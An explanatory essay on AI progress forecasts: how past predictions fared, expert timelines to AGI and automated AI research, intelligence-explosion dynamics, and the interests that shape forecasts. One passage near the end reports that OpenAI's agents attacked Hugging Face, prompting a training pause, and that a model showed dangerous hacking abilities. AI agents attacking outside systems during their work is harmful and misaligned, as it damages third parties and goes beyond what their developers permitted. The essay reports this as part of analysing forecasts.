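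The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* supports the main finding, concluding from the LiveCodeBench result that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An earlier paper from the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other tests. This evidence is stronger than that in Todd's article because the institute recorded the forecasts in advance and is reporting its own panel's errors.

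However, the programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The set had only 15 problems, according to a comment published with the institute's post. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had together already solved three, so it added only two to the total.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less well supported than his finding that most people expected progress to be slower than it was. He made only five formal forecasts that he could check, and several of the questions run until the end of 2026 or later. He compared central estimates with recent figures rather than calculating a score across many finished questions. Company leaders made public statements, often without probabilities, so nobody can score them in the same way as the panel. Superforecasters and experts also gave almost identical answers on the Millennium question for 2030, so it doesn't support ranking one above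 the other.

Todd also has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Most of his measures are not about discovery. Revenue can grow quickly because models are good at routine work, and a high score on FrontierMath shows that a model can solve problems whose answers are already known. Todd had thought there might be a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas.

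### Forecasts that were too fast

The oldest well-known forecast of AI discovery was much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Even if that proof fulfils the prediction, it came 28 years after the deadline.

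Recent forecasts have missed by much less. Hassabis's year and a half ended around the middle of 2026, and OpenAI produced the proof in September. His forecast was only a few months off for AI as a whole, though it was too optimistic about his own company, Google DeepMind.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI advances extremely quickly, also predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so developments it placed a year ahead have taken about 13 to 17 months. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have overestimated revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

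In 2023 Dario Amodei expected AI models to start connecting scattered facts in biology soon. By 2026 their clearest discoveries were in mathematics. The cancer treatments that Co-Scientist proposed were still unproven, as was the usefulness of Anthropic's enzyme system.

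## What experts now expect by 2030, and why they disagree

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said he expected AI with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel that spring, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. Some are about discoveries, some about a system that can do AI research, and some about AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

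### The forecasts still open

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that systems would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The unit distance disproof exceeded the 2026 forecast within seven months. The 2028 forecast will be hard to score, because OpenAI didn't define a significant discovery, and an optimist could argue that the proofs of autumn 2026 already qualify.

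Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is more cautious about the greatest discoveries. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AI will close the gap with Einstein "maybe not in the next few years" but probably within 20 years.

In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI extended current trends to the end of the decade and predicted that many sciences would have AI assistants comparable to those programmers already used. It expected these assistants to eventually raise productivity by 10–20% on the tasks they help with.

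Other forecasts are about research on AI itself. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system could set its own research questions.

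Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

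*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites "tentative extrapolations" in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Its authors include Hinton, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

The table also includes broader forecasts. Amodei's comes from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), which repeats another outlet's account of his remarks at Davos. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, gave his forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The researchers' forecast comes from AI Impacts, which surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences.

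| What has to happen | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes "more significant discoveries" | OpenAI, November 2025 | 2028 or later | None, though OpenAI said it could be wrong |
| Many sciences have AI assistants comparable to the coding assistants of 2025 | Epoch AI, 2025 | By 2030 | Growth in computing continues |
| AI closes the gap with Einstein | Hinton, June 2026 | Within about 20 years | None reported |
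| AI automates AI research projects that last months | Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue |
| An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028, as a target | OpenAI says it will slow or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough |
| A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Median slightly before mid-2028 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
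| AI is "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Amodei, January 2025 | 2027 or early 2028 | None reported |
| AI has the full range of human mental abilities | Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | None reported |
| One system passes a set of tests for "general AI" | Metaculus, July 2026 | Median of October 2032 | None |
| AI can do any economically valuable task as well as people | Karpathy, October 2025 | In about a decade | None |
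| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts' survey, December 2024 | Median of 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has described four scenarios for 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and it considers all four plausible. The scenarios are useful for planning, but nobody can score them as forecasts because almost any outcome will fit one of them.

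The LEAP forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median would be after 2050.

Hassabis has made the largest recent revision to his forecast. He told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or sooner, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he was "updating nearer and nearer", in a profile that Mint reprinted as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Other outlets give different figures for early 2026, so the timing of each change is less certain than the overall shift to an earlier date.

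### How much depends on the definition

Only some of these thresholds require a discovery. An Automated Coder could replace every programmer at an AI company without having any new ideas about physics. Metaculus's tests include holding a long conversation with judges and assembling a model car from instructions, so a system could make important discoveries and still fail because it was poor at controlling a robot. Amodei's "almost all tasks" could exclude open-ended research, since research is a small share of human work.

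AI could also surpass people at discovery long before it meets the LEAP threshold. If AI became the best mathematician, chemist and physicist in the world but remained worse than good therapists and primary school teachers, it would not qualify. Someone could therefore forecast AGI in 2050 and still expect major discoveries by 2030.

Hassabis includes invention in his definition, so his forecast comes closest to the higher threshold in the first section. However, his proposed test differs between reports of the October profile. The Free Press Journal gives the 1911 version, but in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the system has to reach Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what people knew in 1901. The 1901 cutoff would keep the equivalence principle out of the corpus, but this version tests different discoveries, including special relativity.

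Respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave answers that fit together poorly. Their median date for machines that do every task better than workers was 2042, but their median for solving a math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. A machine that outdid every mathematician and cost less would probably make progress on such problems quickly, though the answers don't strictly conflict, since it could still fail on a problem that no mathematician can solve. The respondents may not have compared the two questions.

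Experts would still disagree even if they agreed on a definition. Experts on the LEAP panel all answered the same question about AI and the Millennium problems, yet their probabilities for 2040 varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that panellists with similar forecasts often had very different reasons. Some attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff.

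### Extending the trends

The simplest argument for rapid progress by 2030 is that progress has been rapid and nothing has yet stopped it. Epoch AI calls extrapolation a strong baseline for predicting AI because arguments for an imminent slowdown have often been unconvincing. It considered whether larger models might stop improving, whether developers might run out of data, electricity or money, and whether they might use their computing power for other things. It concluded that each was possible but none was likely to stop growth before 2030.

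Events since then have mostly supported this. For example, GPT-5.2 achieved a score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems that the median LEAP expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

Epoch AI's own forecast for mathematics was also too low. It predicted that by 2030 AI would be able to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. GPT-6 Astra went well beyond that in September 2026 by writing the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. Epoch AI had extrapolated scores on existing tests, which can show when AI will solve those tests but is little help in predicting what AI will do afterwards.

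Forecasters who doubt the trends reply that test scores are a poor measure of useful work. Epoch AI found seven studies of how AI affects software engineering. Six reported that AI made programmers 20–70% faster or more productive, but the seventh, arguably the most thorough, found that it slowed them down by 20%. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI can do well on tests without raising productivity. This objection was stronger in 2025, when nearly all the evidence was test scores. It doesn't apply to a proof of an open problem, because the proof is what mathematicians want. In most other sciences, however, the evidence is still mainly test scores and ratings.

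A trend can also end because a resource runs out. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the computers for training one leading model would cost more than $100 billion and need gigawatts of electricity. The median LEAP expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. A training run using five gigawatts would take about 5% of that capacity, so electricity is unlikely to be an absolute limit, though supplying five gigawatts to connected sites would still be difficult.

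Money looks like less of a constraint than it did in 2025. Epoch AI's forecast depended on AI companies' revenue growing fast enough to justify such spending, and that revenue has since grown faster than superforecasters expected. Higher revenue makes it easier for developers to pay for larger models, though it doesn't show that AI can make discoveries.

Data may run short sooner. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers can make up some of the shortfall with model-generated data, which works best where a computer can separate good attempts from bad ones.

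### Whether other sciences will follow mathematics

Optimists expect AI to advance first in mathematics and programming, where models can learn from automatic checks, and then in other fields as developers build simulators and automated laboratories. The lead in the first two fields has become much clearer since 2025, as AI has proved important theorems while its findings in biology remain preliminary. It is less clear that other fields will follow by 2030.

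Chan and colleagues say the key question about data is whether such learning will spread to other fields. They think AI research is well suited to it, because an AI agent can make a change, run a test and quickly see whether the result is better. They expect biology to rely more on feedback from real experiments, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

Karpathy made a related criticism on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may produce a very long solution and learn only whether the final answer was right. Training then strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including any mistakes. A researcher would instead review the work and learn different things from different parts of it.

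This problem is worse when answers are hard to check. A biologist who spends a year on a failed drug may not know whether the hypothesis was wrong, the dose was too low or the cells were contaminated. A model given only the result "failed" would learn almost nothing from that year of work.

One reply is that skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to others. A model trained on proofs also practises breaking a problem into parts, noticing contradictions and abandoning a bad approach, all of which help in biology. But Kirgis and colleagues found that agents that were good at engineering had poor research judgement, which is evidence against relying on such carry-over. A similar test of late-2026 systems would be more informative.

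Even if AI became excellent at biology, the results might arrive after 2030. Epoch AI expects that few if any drugs approved by then will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, let alone those of 2030, because drugs need laboratory work and clinical trials. It does expect AI to affect the early stages of drug development by then. It also notes that regulators could avoid some of the delay, as they do when they let makers of some vaccines update them each year without a completely new approval.

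Forecasters in biology therefore have to distinguish between reaching a correct conclusion and knowing that it is correct. Suppose an AI system works out the cause of a disease in 2029, and a trial confirms it in 2034. The system will have made the discovery by 2030, but anyone judging the forecast that year would see only an untested hypothesis.

### Choosing what to work on

People chose nearly all the problems behind the successes of 2026, and Bisht and colleagues named the choice of problem as one of four obstacles to autonomous discovery. OpenAI's figures from its own research staff fit this. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

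These figures show what OpenAI's researchers ask agents to do, which may differ from what the agents could do. Researchers might keep the work of choosing problems for themselves because they enjoy it. A good question can also fit in one sentence, while testing it takes thousands of lines of code, so counting text would make planning look rare even if agents did all of it.

Some evidence suggests that models can judge research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas in AI research would work. In its August update, the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste" on tasks with checkable answers.

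This weakens the claim that models can't tell which ideas are promising. But a model that can pick the better of two proposals may be unable to think of either, and these tests can only include ideas that someone has already tried. The tests also cover only AI research, where an idea is good if it improves a score. History and ecology have no such score, and good researchers in those fields may disagree about which questions matter.

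### Whether language models are the wrong design

Some critics expect current methods to fall short no matter how much computing power developers add. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper on convex hulls, said in September 2026 that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He favours world models, as Zahavy does. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026, he rejected the idea that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

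The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what is in their training data. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's view, which was about human-level intelligence in general. A system might prove theorems that no person can prove and still be unable to learn to clear a table the way a child does.

Both sides can also cite the mathematical results as support. A language model wrote the proofs, which counts against the view that such models cannot reason. But the systems often relied on Lean, a program built entirely from symbols and rules, so Marcus could say that they succeeded by adding the symbolic tools he had recommended. The unit distance proof is harder for him to explain this way, because the model found it in one attempt and people formalised it later.

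Hassabis and Karpathy agree about much of what AI models still lack, and differ mainly over how long it will take to fix. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis wants models to learn continually from experience, remember details over long periods and reason more consistently. Karpathy also lists continual learning. Hassabis expects AGI by 2029, while Karpathy's estimate of a decade puts it at about 2035.

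Developers may not need to fix all of them for a system to make discoveries. FunSearch and the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes both built on earlier findings by passing them on as text. But notes may be a poor substitute for learning over several years, and no system has yet run a research programme for that long.

### Using AI to speed up AI research

If AI can do AI research, it might fix its remaining weaknesses much sooner than people could. In the extreme case, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, better AI produces still better AI and years of progress happen within months. This possibility explains much of the gap between forecasts. Someone who thinks current models lack three essential abilities may still expect AGI by 2030 if they also expect millions of AI systems to be working on all three soon.

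Companies have reported that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of this work. Anthropic's figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, show that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026. The share of its AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI reported that its researchers were each running more experiments, but noted that they also had much more computing power. Its agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

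*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see such figures as the beginning of an intelligence explosion, while others see them as a sign of better tools, like the programming languages that spared people from writing machine code. Those languages automated most of what programmers used to do, and the programmers moved on to the work that remained.

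The AI Futures Project uses the current speed-up in software engineering to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the increase over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make the work 20 times as fast. The increase therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

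The answer changes a lot with the starting figure:

| Present speed of engineers with AI | Time for the increase to double | Time until they are 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times normal, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 5 months | 44 months |
| Twice normal, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 times normal, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.6 months | 10 months |

The lowest figure comes from a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The figure from the survey of Anthropic's staff is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. The calculation also assumes that the increase keeps doubling at the same rate, while the group's full model allows that rate to change.

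The group says its members tried not to look at the results when choosing their estimates, but may have been biased towards their existing views. One member, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### Why a faster start may not become an explosion

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Economists describe this with *r*, the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more AI researchers, because each computer can run more of them.

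Suppose the total effort doubles in the first 12 months, and the next doubling takes twice as much work. If *r* is 1.5, there are 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes about 8.5 months. If *r* is 0.5, there are only about 1.4 times as many, so it takes about 17 months.

| Value of *r* | First doubling of effort | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
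| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Progress speeds up only when *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain because they come from limited data on how human researchers improved AI in the past. Chan and colleagues say the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

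When *r* is 1.5, the doublings in the example shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can't happen unless the time per loop rapidly approaches zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which suggests that the loop has a minimum length unless developers find a way to improve models without retraining them. Growth could still accelerate for a long time without becoming infinite, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough to change what happens by 2030.

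Computing power could be a tighter limit. AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence Chan and colleagues cite suggests better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Better software might be enough if small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. Outsiders don't know which is true because the companies have most of the relevant data.

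Some research tasks may also resist automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find two ways automation can overcome diminishing returns: advances in one area of research help others, and greater economic output pays for more research. In their model, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Nobody has determined which tasks those will be or how much they will slow the rest.

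Companies or governments might also decide to slow down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it also restricted work on Astra when it found signs that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. In the week after that restriction, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI tracked, but researchers' use of other models offset about 85% of the reduction. Such pauses may therefore delay the most capable models more than they delay research in general. The AI Futures Project leaves decisions to slow down out of its forecasts, so Kokotajlo's date is earlier than the one he would give if he expected governments to intervene.

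Faster AI research would shorten only some of the delays outside AI. Chan and colleagues think that even AI that surpassed people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress, because people would still have to run experiments, obtain special materials and comply with regulations. They also think AI could surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general. If so, by 2030 AI could be far ahead of people in some sciences and only useful in others.

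### What the forecasters have to gain

Companies that forecast powerful AI also sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, and a forecast that AI will soon do original research gives investors a reason to pay. OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is also a target for its own staff, and OpenAI itself will decide whether the target has been met unless it lets outsiders check. By its own measurements, it met its earlier goal of an automated research intern on time.

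Hassabis has a stake in the subject. Exame reports that he is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chairs Google DeepMind. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs and raised $2.1 billion in 2026. According to Tom's Guide, he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Wanting to prepare people for AGI gives him a reason to emphasise early dates, even if he believes everything he says.

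Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's report, though Epoch AI says the conclusions are its own. The paper by Chan and colleagues has co-authors employed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed it in a personal capacity. They call for auditors inside AI companies and other rules that would cost their employers money, so a wish to sell AI doesn't fully explain their position, although warning that a product may become uncontrollably powerful also advertises its power.

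Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Financial interest could explain this, but so could self-selection, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join these companies. Company researchers may also know more because they see models before the public does, and 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced systems for internal use.

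Company forecasts have not always been too optimistic. OpenAI's expectations for 2026, for example, were modest. A forecaster's interests are a good reason to ask for evidence and a precise threshold, but they aren't enough to tell whether the forecast is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds world models, and it will find investors more easily if they believe language models have reached their limits. Academics who have spent decades on a problem may not want to believe that a machine will solve it in an afternoon. Daniel Litt had staked money and his reputation on the sceptical side, but he conceded his bet.
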